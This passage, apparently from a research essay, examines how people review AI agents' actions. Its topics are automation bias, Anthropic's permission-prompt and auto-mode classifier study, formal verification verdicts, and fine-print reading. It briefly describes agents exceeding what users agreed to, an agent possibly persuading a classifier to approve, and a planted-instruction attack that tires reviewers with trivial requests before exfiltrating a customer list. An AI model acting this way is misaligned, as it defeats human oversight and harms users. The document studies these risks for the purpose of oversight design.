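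But the researchers wrote these explanations by hand, and each one included the correct verdict. In a typical one, participants read that the plan was wrong because the robot never moved a certain ball to its room. They read this before deciding, whereas those judging unexplained plans learned the outcome only afterwards. Participants still misjudged 12% of the explained plans, which is perhaps the more surprising result. The experiment is evidence for giving people a true verdict with a specific reason, which is much closer to a failed formal check with a counterexample than to an agent's defence of its own plan.

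The form of those explanations is still worth copying, because each pointed to a step that the reader could find in the plan. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes research by Vasconcelos, Krishna and others, which found that people weigh the effort of using an explanation against its benefits. They tend to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task, and to accept the AI's answer when checking the explanation would be as hard as doing the task. This fits the screening experiment, where rationales changed decisions only on the criteria that evaluators couldn't check.

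An explanation can also help reviewers spot mistakes using knowledge that only they have. Suppose the agent writes that it counted two equal payments within a week as a double charge. A reviewer who remembers that the shop let customers pay for one product in two instalments in March will see the mistake at once. The formal properties don't cover the instalment offer because nobody thought of it when writing them, and a verdict of "passed" would not remind the reviewer of it. This is the strongest case for including prose on an approval screen, but it depends on the explanation accurately describing the agent's method.

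People may not recognise how useful such explanations are. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants undervalued explanations that complemented their private information and improved their accuracy. Participants acted as lenders, with an AI that predicted who would default. They were more likely to override the AI when they learned that it penalised women or borrowers who weren't white. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and deliberately avoided the explanations. A reviewer under pressure to clear a queue has a similar motive to avoid the explanation.

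Knowing a model's reasons doesn't always lead to better decisions, even when the reasons are real. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which an AI read biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants saw the keywords behind each prediction. They were 4.5 points more likely to override it when the keywords concerned gender instead of the job, but those overrides were no more accurate than the others. An answer can be right even when the reason for it is bad. If the shop's agent had copied its forty names from a complaint email, a reviewer who learned this might reasonably refuse the batch, even though all forty customers were owed the money.

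For the refund batch, the most useful explanation would be one that made the payment records quicker to check. Three of the forty refunds are bad. If the reviewer looks up k of them at random, the chance of missing all three is

C(40 − k, 3) / C(40, 3)

where C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose three items from n. Suppose the agent writes only that it confirmed every double charge, and finding a customer's payments takes 30 seconds. In five minutes the reviewer can check ten refunds, and the chance of finding at least one bad one is 59%. Now suppose that the agent lists the two payment numbers for each refund, which cuts a lookup to ten seconds. The same five minutes cover thirty refunds, and the chance rises to 99%.

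This check works even if the agent invented the missing payment numbers, because the lookups would fail. But the reviewer has to open the records, and a complete-looking list of eighty payment numbers may persuade a busy person not to.

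## How repeated requests and automatic verdicts affect reviewers

A reviewer who should open the payment records usually has other work to do, and most requests are fine. Under these conditions, people tend to rely on an automatic system's output instead of checking for themselves. Psychologists call this automation bias and studied it in aviation long before language models existed.

### Two errors in a simulated cockpit

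Skitka's *Automation*, a report written for NASA in the late 1990s, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

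The aid was right about 88 of the 100 events, stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on six. Missing an event because the aid is silent is an omission error, and following a wrong instruction despite evidence against it is a commission error. The table gives the average number of events that students handled correctly. The figures for wrong instructions are calculated from the other averages.

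| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong (6) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All (100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

On the twelve events where the aid failed, students with the aid got fewer than half right, while students without it got nearly all right. The aid still raised the total score because it helped with the other 88 events.

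Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how often it is right. It raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 52 when it was wrong, so it helps overall if it is right more than 80% of the time (52/(13 + 52)). But if a mistake made when the aid is wrong does ten times as much harm as any other mistake, the aid has to be right about 98% of the time. Approval requests are closer to the second case, since a false approval often does more harm than a false refusal.

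The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, but they still followed its wrong instructions. Both kinds of error were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), which credits the work to Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, presents the results as a warning about cockpit design.

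In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could check the aid's instructions, some that they must, and some were also taught about commission and omission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. The lesson about errors reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 with the ordinary training, but did not reduce omission errors. Telling students that they must check, adding a second crew member, and displaying "Verify" had no detectable effect on either kind of error. Adding "please check carefully" to every request on an approval screen would probably not reduce errors either.

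### How common the bias is with newer systems

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, links complacency to situations where manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. An approval request that interrupts a programmer's own work creates that competition.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the bias persists with AI tools but varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. It describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. Refusing an AI action often takes more effort than approving it, because the reviewer has to explain what is wrong or find another way to finish the task.

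Some results point the other way. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the United States Military Academy and the general public identified aircraft, saw advice, and could then change their answers. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they switched to wrong advice. However, they had committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas a reviewer usually sees the agent's proposal first. The experiment also could not detect omission errors, because participants always received advice.

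Experience and motivation also seem to matter. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in. All four studies that did not find the bias used experts on tasks that matched their work. Three of the nine also used experts on such tasks, but they found much weaker evidence of the bias. This is a reason to be cautious about any experiment on paid testers, including the largest one on approving an agent's actions.

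### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

In a study by Anthropic, 1,053 paid professionals did coding work with the company's agent, Claude Code, in a workspace built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and a research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also tested the same commands on auto mode, a feature in which a learned classifier decides in the user's place.

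The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports that only the classifier stopped 800 commands and only the tester stopped six. These figures imply that both stopped 137 and neither stopped about 110.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
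| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A company could combine the classifier with human reviewers by sending them only the commands that the classifier allowed. If the reviewers behaved as the testers did, they would stop six more dangerous commands, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, presumably because dangerous commands that the classifier labels harmless often look harmless to people too.

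A formal check might leave people with easier work, because anyone who opens the payment records may clearly see what the check misses, such as the single payments in the refund batch.

### Does the hundredth request get less attention?

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like habituation, in which people respond less to a repeated signal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same process in companies that run many agents, where reviewers scrutinize repeated requests less and less until their review becomes reflexive.

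But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people rather than the same people when fresh and when tired. Testers who click through without reading may reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have contained more careless people from the start. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group or whether the timing of the command was randomized.

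Habituation doesn't explain most of the misses, even if it caused the whole drop. Testers approved 83% of the dangerous commands early on. If they had all stayed that alert, the overall catch rate would have been about 17% instead of 13.6%. Cutting the number of requests is still worthwhile, but in this study it would have closed only a small part of the gap between the testers and the classifier.

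The drop could also mean either that the testers became worse at telling good commands from dangerous ones or that they only became readier to approve. Signal detection theory separates these two changes. Suppose the testers approved 97% of good commands early in the session, the share of prompts that users approve in real use. They approved 83% of dangerous commands at that point, so their sensitivity (d′), or ability to tell the two apart, would be 0.93. After 50 prompts they approved 95% of dangerous commands. If they still approved 97% of good ones, their sensitivity fell to 0.24, which is barely better than chance. It stayed at 0.93 if they now approved 99.5% of good ones.

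If reviewers have become worse at telling bad requests from good ones, a company could give them breaks or a clearer display. If they have only become readier to approve, it could make refusing easier or occasionally plant a bad request to remind them that bad requests exist. Choosing between these remedies requires knowing how often testers refused ordinary commands early on and later, which Anthropic has not published.

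Attackers could also exploit habituation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind's work on attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. For example, a planted instruction might make an agent ask permission for fifty trivial steps before requesting approval to send a customer list to a stranger.

### How far Anthropic's result reaches

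The testers had little reason to be careful, because the code was not theirs and a mistake would not hurt them. Some may also have assumed that nothing in a study could do real damage. People protecting their own files might catch far more than 13.6%.

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety system had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This suggests that the classifier's advantage extends beyond the artificial workspace. But users chose their own mode, and people who choose auto mode may give their agents different work.

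Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. It did not report how many good commands the testers or the classifier stopped, so the two catch rates alone can't show which judged better. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives some of this information for an earlier version of the classifier, which blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

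In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the dangerous action but wrongly classified it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The refund batch is hard to judge for the same reason, because it depends on what the customer service manager meant by "charged twice".

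Anthropic removes the agent's messages, including its explanations, from the classifier's input so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the results that the agent's tools return. When engineers left both in, the classifier did worse on actions that had gone too far. This is a small piece of evidence against showing explanations, at least to a machine reviewer.

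These results don't show how a formal guarantee would perform, because the 89% is a learned classifier's success rate on one set of commands. The study also didn't vary what the testers saw, so it can't show whether a verdict or an explanation would have helped them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and its earlier post calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who already checks every action carefully.

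### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Claude Code sometimes presents a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. They reject only 3% of requests to run a single command. Anthropic suggests that users scrutinise plans more closely. That would fit habituation, since users see one plan per task but dozens of command requests.

Other explanations fit the same numbers. Plans may be wrong more often than commands, because writing a plan involves guessing what the user wants, while most commands only read a file or run a test. Plans are also written in ordinary language, so people who can't follow a shell command can still object to a plan.

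People may reject a plan because they want it revised, rather than because they distrust the agent. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed drafted plans with their agents, asked questions and sent the plans back for changes, because changing a plan takes less work than changing finished code. On this reading, rejecting a plan is part of drafting it, whereas refusing a command interrupts work already under way. The interviews support this reading best, but they covered only 17 people, 12 of them at one company.

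An experiment could separate these explanations by planting the same fault in a plan for some reviewers and in a command for others. If reviewers caught it much more often in the plan, worse plans or more editing would not fully explain the difference in rejection rates.

Moving approval to the plan would still leave reviewers unable to catch some errors. Several of the developers treated a good plan as evidence that the agent's work was good. "Refund everyone charged twice in March" is a good plan, but the three wrong customers appear only when the agent draws up the batch.

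Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. These users may still be supervising the agent by interrupting it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Anthropic's data on deployed agents suggest that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt more often.

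### What people take "verified" to mean

A machine-checked guarantee would reach these same reviewers as a short verdict, so its effect depends on what they think it covers. In the study of password managers by Carreira and colleagues, three of ten users thought that a few icons covered the entire product. When asked what the icon meant, five of the ten mentioned formal verification, and the other five said something about security, for instance that the passwords were safe. Verification can establish a security property, but it can also establish other properties, such as that a generated password has the requested length. The researchers acknowledge that their explanation of the icon may have caused some of the confusion.

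Carreira and colleagues then surveyed 200 people about what would make them more willing to use a password manager. "Being mathematically correct" appealed to 86.5%, and a certificate from the "Password Manager Security Group", which they had invented, appealed to 76.5%. The survey described mathematical correctness as making features "as trustworthy as a mathematical proof", which told participants how much to trust the guarantee but not what had been proved. One participant valued it "because mathematics doesn't lie", and more than half gave security as a reason.

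These answers show that people like the sound of a proof, but not that they can tell a relevant proof from an irrelevant one, or even from an invented badge. The survey also listed only attractive items. When Tausch and colleagues asked people to entrust an inheritance to an AI adviser, reading that mathematical proof backed the adviser did not increase their trust in it. A "passed" label may therefore have less influence than the survey suggests, especially on someone who has just read the details of an action.

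In *VeriPlan*, Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to an approval screen. Their planning assistant turns a user's wishes into formal rules, has GPT-4 draft a plan, and runs a model checker to find any rules the plan breaks. Twelve people tried the full system, two versions with one feature removed, and a plain language model. On seven-point scales, they rated the full system significantly higher than the plain model for performance, usefulness and satisfaction. Participants called the checker a "safety net" and worried less about undetected errors.

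It is unknown whether users were right to worry less, because Lee and colleagues did not report how many plans were correct or how many errors people caught. "Performance" here means how good the plans seemed. The system could also call a plan "valid" without checking it against every rule. Users set each rule's strictness with a slider, and the system checked each plan against a random selection of rules in which the looser ones appeared less often.

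A rule could also be wrong. One published template is meant to express that a robot keeps cleaning until it finishes or its battery runs out:

G(cleaning U (finished ∨ ¬battery dead))

Here ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Because of the stray ¬, a robot that never cleans satisfies the formula as long as its battery has charge. A checker would correctly report that the robot's plan obeys this rule, and a user who relied on the verdict would approve a plan that leaves the floor dirty.

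More encouragingly, the same study tested a version in which users kept the checker but could no longer correct the rules. They rated this version significantly lower than the full system on performance, usefulness and satisfaction, and five of the twelve gave up after at most two attempts because the rules were wrong. One of them said that without being able to confirm the rules, "I can't trust the material it produces." So people discount a verdict when they can see that the property behind it is wrong. The experiments on reading formal properties showed that it is harder to notice when a rule is missing.

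### Where the saved attention goes

Critics of automatic verdicts argue that seeing "passed" makes people more likely to stop checking. Defenders can reply that people should stop checking what the machine has established and spend the time on the rest. Both could be right about different reviewers, and the refund batch shows how those reviewers differ.

Suppose a reviewer has five minutes. Without a verdict, the reviewer spends two minutes confirming the cards, amounts and total, then has time to look up six of the forty customers at 30 seconds each. By the formula in the previous section, this gives a 39% chance of finding at least one of the three who paid once. With a verdict, three outcomes are possible.

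| What the reviewer does | Customers looked up | Chance of finding a bad refund |
|---|---|---|
| Spends all five minutes on double charges | 10 | 59% |
| Pockets the two minutes saved | 6 | 39% |
| Takes "passed" as a reason to hurry | 2 | 15% |

The verdict improves the review only if the reviewer makes more than six lookups. (It also prevents errors in the cards, amounts and total, which a hurried person might have missed.)

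Skitka's experiments are the best evidence that people check less when they have an automated aid, but they don't quite match the case of formal checks. The simulator's aid failed on events it was supposed to monitor, so checking less was always risky. A sound formal check doesn't fail on the conditions it covers, so reviewers can safely check those less. The danger is that they will also pay less attention to conditions that nobody formalised.

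Developers seem to use test results both to replace code review and to guide it. Several developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct and reviewed the results instead of the code. One said that with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code at all. But they also used failed tests to decide which parts of the code to examine, a choice that passed tests usually don't help with.

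There is little evidence that reviewers shift their attention to the unproved part on their own. In Skitka's simulator, the aid announced almost every event, so students could have given more attention to the joystick tracking task. Their tracking did not improve significantly, and they found the work no easier. A reviewer in the middle of another project is at least as likely to give the saved attention to that project as to the double charges.

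The wording of the verdict may matter. Reviewers can read a bare "passed" as advice to approve, which invites commission errors, or as the absence of an alarm, which invites omission errors. "No violation of these three conditions; double charges not checked" is harder to take as advice, and it shows the reviewer what to check next. But someone has to know about the gap to write that, and they could often have added the missing condition instead. This wording is most useful when a condition is known but hard to formalise, such as whether an email is insulting.

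*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests asking reviewers a question at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" For the refund batch, a good answer would be that all forty customers paid twice. Answering takes more thought than responding to the word "Verify", but if the question appeared on every request, people would probably learn to answer it without thinking. The paper also argues that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. A clerk who has not looked up a double charge for a year may take longer to recognise one or no longer know which records to open.

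### What European law asks of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. They must also be able to understand the system's limits and detect anomalies, a requirement that Dhanorkar and colleagues point to. "High-risk" covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so the article probably wouldn't apply to a shop's refund agent or an ordinary coding agent.

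Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 would apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. A company that relies on the article should check which date applies to its kind of system.

When Skitka taught students about automation bias, they followed fewer wrong instructions from an automated aid but missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce. A reviewer with the same training might more often question a "passed" verdict that contradicts the payment records, but still not open the records when nothing on the screen suggests a problem.

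For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Skitka's pairs made as many errors as students working alone, but they shared a screen, and the second student had multiplication problems to solve. Two reviewers who check the evidence independently could do better. If each caught half of the bad actions and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch 75%. If both relied on the same "passed" verdict, they would mostly miss the same bad actions, so the second reviewer would catch few additional ones.

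## What people do with contracts they sign

A standard-form contract, which uses the same wording for every customer, usually comes with a simpler description, such as an advertisement, a salesperson's promise or a short summary. Normally only the contract is binding, much as only the formal property restrains an agent. But customers mostly decide based on the description and accept the contract's exact wording along with it. The refund reviewer, who sees three conditions beside the model's claim that all forty customers paid twice, could easily rely on the claim and accept the conditions in the same way.

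Contracts differ from formal properties in who writes the exact text and whom it binds. The seller writes the fine print, which binds the customer, whereas the reviewer's own company can write a property, which restrains the agent. The customer's main risk is therefore a harmful clause, such as a hidden fee, while the reviewer's is a missing condition. Contracts are the easier test in this respect, because reading every line of one will reveal the fee, but reading every line of the refund property won't reveal the missing condition about double charges.

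Customers usually can't change a contract's terms, so skipping them may be sensible, whereas someone reviewing an AI's action can refuse it or send it back. Reviewers therefore probably read more than customers do. The two situations are more alike if the company that sells the agent also supplies the formal property to be guaranteed, because the reviewer, like the customer, is then reading the seller's exact wording.

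### Who opens the licence

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two potential buyers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement, the contract that governs use of the software, and most of those read no more than a small part.

Opening a web page takes almost no effort, so Bakos and colleagues conclude that the real obstacle is the effort of reading and understanding the terms. Putting a property on the approval screen saves the reviewer a click, but the reviewer still has to read and understand it. *Read but Not Understood?* (Schwarcz, Cude and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which people received a 28-page bank agreement and were free to read it as they would any contract. Fewer than 5% recalled that it mentioned arbitration, a private procedure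 that replaces going to court. Three short conditions are much easier to take in than 28 pages, so neither study predicts how many reviewers would ignore a property.

Some economists argue that a few careful buyers can keep a contract fair for everyone, even if most customers skip the terms, because the seller offers everyone the same terms and doesn't want to lose the careful buyers. But if only one or two customers in 1,000 read the terms, that may be too few to influence the seller.

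A single approval request usually has one reviewer, so nobody else can catch what that reviewer misses. But a property that comes with a popular payment tool is like a standard contract, since many companies use the same text. Suppose 1,000 companies use it and each has a 0.1% chance of reading it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, and it rises to 86% if each has a 0.2% chance. If that company notices a missing condition and reports it, all the others benefit. For a property that only five people ever see, the chance at the same rates is at most 1%. Companies therefore have a reason to share properties instead of each writing its own, as long as users can easily report gaps.

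### Reading the clause that decides the case

People who misunderstand a contract may not have read it. To find out how well people understand terms they do read, Schwarcz and colleagues recruited about 2,500 Americans who had helped to choose a home insurance policy, and analysed answers from 2,440. Each person judged whether insurance would cover certain losses. One group of 974 answered from what they already believed about a typical policy. The other 1,466 also saw just the relevant excerpt from the most common policy template in the United States, and could look at it while they answered. The four excerpts totalled 756 words.

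The earthquake excerpt starts with a broad promise to insure against direct physical loss to the property. It then excludes any loss that earth movement, including an earthquake, causes directly or indirectly. At the end, it makes an exception to the exclusion for direct loss by fire. For any physical loss to the home, the rule is therefore:

covered = ¬(caused by earth movement) ∨ (direct loss by fire)

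If an earthquake cracks the walls, the insurer doesn't pay. If the earthquake starts a fire that damages the home, it does.

The table gives the results for all seven cases, adjusted for differences between the groups. An answer counted as accurate if the person chose "probably" or "definitely" on the correct side of a five-point scale, so someone choosing at random would be accurate 40% of the time. "Confident" means very or extremely confident.

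| Loss | Correct answer | Accurate without text | Accurate with text | Confident without text | Confident with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake damages home | Not covered | 39.2% | 72.4% | 49.6% | 59.5% |
| Earthquake starts a fire | Covered | 62.2% | 37.0% | 46.3% | 54.7% |
| Customer of a home business slips on the path | Not covered | 48.3% | 63.7% | 35.7% | 45.7% |
| Friend slips on the path | Covered | 51.7% | 65.7% | 39.0% | 45.6% |
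| Deck collapses, owner unaware of termites | Not covered | 39.1% | 20.1% | 32.3% | 57.2% |
| Deck collapses, owner ignored termite warnings | Not covered | 58.9% | 59.7% | 37.5% | 59.9% |
| Faulty switch starts a fire | Covered | 53.1% | 20.6% | 39.5% | 40.8% |

The text raised accuracy in three cases, lowered it in three and made no real difference in one. Across all seven, average accuracy was 50% without the text and 48% with it, while the share of confident people rose from 40% to 52%. Other cases would have given different averages, but in these seven, people who were given the deciding clause did no better overall than people who relied on general beliefs.

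Both earthquake cases used the same excerpt, and in both it pushed people towards "not covered". That made them more accurate about the damaged home but less accurate about the fire, so their average accuracy over the pair rose only from 51% to 55%. In signal detection terms, the excerpt mostly shifted people's threshold for answering "not covered" and hardly improved their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell covered cases from uncovered ones. The excerpt about slipping helped much more, raising average accuracy over its pair from 50% to 65%. It excludes claims connected with a business in the home, and nothing further down reverses that.

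Schwarcz and colleagues suspect that people read until they find what looks like an answer, then stop or pay less attention. In one case, a homeowner had seen a faulty switch spark and had stopped using it. The excerpt excludes losses from "neglect", which seems to rule out coverage. But it then defines neglect as a failure to protect the property at and after the time of a loss, so nothing the homeowner did before the fire counts. The suspicion fits the results, and people judging formal rules similarly seemed to stop at one winning plan. It is still a guess, because the experiment did not vary the order of the clauses.

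Even the researchers made this mistake, including the two insurance law specialists who had written the cases. They first classed the deck with unnoticed termites as covered, because the excerpt includes hidden insect damage to a building. They changed their minds after several AI models, including OpenAI's o3, pointed to a later clause that requires the damage to result from the collapse of a building or part of one. The policy treats a deck as separate from the building. If specialists misread the clause, it may be more ambiguous than the researchers assumed. Even without that case, the text lowered accuracy in two of the remaining six.

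A reviewer of an agent's actions has a big advantage over these homeowners, because a program applies the property to the action. Given the formula above, a checker would classify both earthquake losses correctly every time. But the people who approve the property can still misread it. Suppose the shop's rule forbids refunds above the original charge, except to cover return postage, unless the customer had a free-returns voucher. An expert who stops reading at "above the original charge" will think the rule is stricter than it is. The deck case suggests that expertise doesn't reliably prevent this mistake, and that a second reader, human or machine, is worth having.

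The approval screen could also show only the part of a rule that decided the case, so that reviewers don't have to read the nested wording. An example is "Above the original charge; allowed because it includes 12 dollars for return postage". Reviewers could then object to the exception itself. None of these experiments tested such a display.

Among people who saw the text, the confident ones were more accurate in six of the seven cases. But in the three cases where the text lowered accuracy, fewer than half of the confident readers were right (45% for the earthquake fire, 31% for the switch and 18% for the deck). A company that let confident reviewers skip a second check would save time on easy properties but lose protection on those with a late exception. Choosing more sophisticated reviewers might not help either, because sophisticated insurance buyers were significantly more accurate than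 everyone else in only one of the seven cases.

### Simpler wording and linked summaries

*Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016) tested whether simpler writing helps, using a survey about risky sexual behaviour, where people had good reason to care who would see their answers. Participants received privacy notices in randomly assigned formats, some simplified according to accepted best practice. Simplification had little or no effect on how well people understood the notice, what they were willing to reveal or what rights they expected to have.

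Ben-Shahar had already co-written a book on the failure of mandatory disclosure, so readers might suspect that the test was biased. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, the two researchers expected this and therefore circulated a draft of the paper before collecting any data.

Other experiments found that simpler wording does help. Schwarcz and colleagues describe one from 1994 in which students and clerical staff answered questions about excerpts from mortgages, leases and loans. The best performers got about half of the answers right with the original wording and two-thirds with a simplified version. In more recent work, even lawyers understood and remembered simplified contracts better. But the people in these experiments were reading in order to answer questions, whereas Ben-Shahar and Chilton's participants had come to fill in a survey.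 Simple wording may help people who are already reading a contract but not persuade others to read it.

Another weakness of a summary is that it isn't the binding text. The interface in *TermSight* (Huang, August and Sundaram, 2026) shows AI-written summaries of at most twelve words beside a company's terms of service, and clicking a summary takes the user to the clause behind it. Colours mark whether a clause favours the company or the user. An approval screen could similarly link each sentence of an explanation to a payment record.

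Twenty people spent ten minutes reading one company's terms in this interface and ten minutes reading another's on an ordinary page. Nineteen preferred the new interface. Participants found reading easier with it, were more willing to read, and felt they understood more. But they correctly answered an average of 2.00 out of six questions about the terms with the summaries and 2.15 without them. The researchers mainly wanted to confirm that the summaries did not harm comprehension, and twenty people are too few to rule out a small effect in either direction.

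This result is partly due to the amount of text. For the social media company, the software divided the terms into 759 pieces and marked 172 as relevant to the user. A reader with ten minutes could spend about three and a half seconds on each marked piece, and only six of them contained answers to the questions. A reviewer with three conditions and a batch of forty refunds has far less to search, so linked summaries could work better on an approval screen than they did here.

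Six of the twenty people first used the links to compare summaries with the original clauses, and at least one of them then relied mainly on the summaries after finding them accurate. That is reasonable if errors are common enough to show up early. But if one explanation in a hundred is false, a reviewer who checks only the first ten has a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of finding nothing wrong, and will probably see the first false one after they have stopped checking.

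### When the promise contradicts the contract

Suppose a salesperson promises free returns, and the customer signs a contract that rules them out without reading it. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine-Print Fraud* (2020), gave survey participants cases like this in four studies. Participants without legal training, unlike those with it, believed that the customer had consented to the written terms and that they would be enforced despite the lie. The fine print also made people less inclined to sue, complain or warn others. Telling them about consumer protection law changed some of their views but did not fully undo the effect.

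In *The Psychology of Misleadingness* (2025), Wilkinson-Ryan asked 1,501 Americans about advertisements with a qualifying footnote. In one case, a shop advertises a refrigerator for 499 dollars, and a customer learns after paying a deposit that the price is 623. In another, a bank offers a "no fee" account but charges anyone with a balance below 500 dollars. In the third, an insurer promises city drivers that "We Cover Everything!", although the policy excludes broken windows.

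About 90% of participants called the refrigerator advertisement misleading, yet nearly half blamed the customer. Roughly three-quarters wanted state law to ban the bank's advertisement, but only a quarter thought the customer should be able to get out of the deal. Around 80% thought the bank's and the insurer's customers had agreed to the terms whether or not they had read the footnote. Only 39% to 52% thought the same of the refrigerator customer, perhaps because people judge a false price more harshly than other kinds of deception.

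Blame also depended on the footnote's wording. When the insurer's footnote only referred readers to the terms and conditions, 69% called the advertisement misleading and 56% blamed the customer. When it specified that glass damage was not covered, 50% called the advertisement misleading and 70% blamed the customer.

A warning such as "double charges not checked" on the refund screen could have the same effect. It may help the reviewer find the three bad refunds, but even if it doesn't, it will probably lead others to blame the reviewer for the mistake. A company that wants to protect itself therefore has a reason to add such warnings even if they don't help reviewers. It should test whether the warnings reduce false approvals before relying on them.

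Reluctance to complain could do more damage in an approval system than in a shop, because a gap in a formal property goes unfixed until somebody reports it. Reviewers may not report a bad refund if they blame themselves for clicking "approve". Survey participants judged strangers in invented cases, so the surveys are only indirect evidence of what reviewers would do after their own mistakes.

American legal scholars have proposed a rule that is kinder to the person who signed. It appears in section 7 of the Restatement of Consumer Contracts, which the American Law Institute published in 2024. A restatement sets out principles for courts, which may follow them but don't have to. Under section 7, a contract or term that a consumer accepted because of a deceptive practice by the business is unenforceable. As Wilkinson-Ryan quotes it, the section counts a practice as deceptive if it has any of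 these effects:

- The standard terms contradict or unreasonably limit an important promise that the business made before the consumer agreed.
- The business obscures an important term or its consequences, including the full cost.
- The business obscures the absence of an important benefit that consumers reasonably expect.

The definition depends on the effect of a practice, so a consumer doesn't have to prove that the business meant to deceive. For example, the terms of the bank's "no fee" account contradict its promise.

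Section 7 is about businesses and consumers, and a shop that approves its own agent's refunds is not being deceived by a seller or entering a new contract. But an approval screen can have the same faults. The model's claim that all forty customers paid twice is a promise that the actual batch contradicts. A bare "passed" obscures the fact that the check didn't establish whether the customers are owed the money, which most people would expect a check on refunds to do.

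A court that follows section 7 can give the promise priority over the written terms, but a gate enforces only the property, so it lets the three refunds through no matter what the explanation claimed. The shop could adopt a rule similar to the court's, under which an approval lapses if the explanation behind it turns out to be false. This would help only if the shop could undo the action, for instance by holding each batch for a day before the money leaves.

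### Summaries that change what people buy

Sellers wrote the promises in those studies, but language models increasingly write the easier account, which can change a reader's decision even when nobody intends to deceive. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) compared people who read a product review with people who read a model's summary of it. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that the 70 participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading the original. That is a difference of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of 62%, though both sources describe it as "32% more likely".

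The researchers had picked examples in which the summary drastically changed the review's tone, for instance from negative to positive. In an earlier version of the work, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) found such reversals in only 1.4% to 2.2% of summaries of Amazon reviews, depending on the model. The most common change was from positive to neutral. If only the reversals raised sales, and each by 32 points, summaries would raise sales by at most 0.7 points on average. The models were also small or old, such as GPT-3.5, and newer ones probably preserve a review's tone better.

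Averages are less reassuring for approvals, where the rare bad action matters most. The experiment shows how strongly a favourable account can affect people in the rare case where the original would have put them off. It doesn't show that the buyers made a mistake, since whether to buy a product has no correct answer in the way that a question about a refund does.

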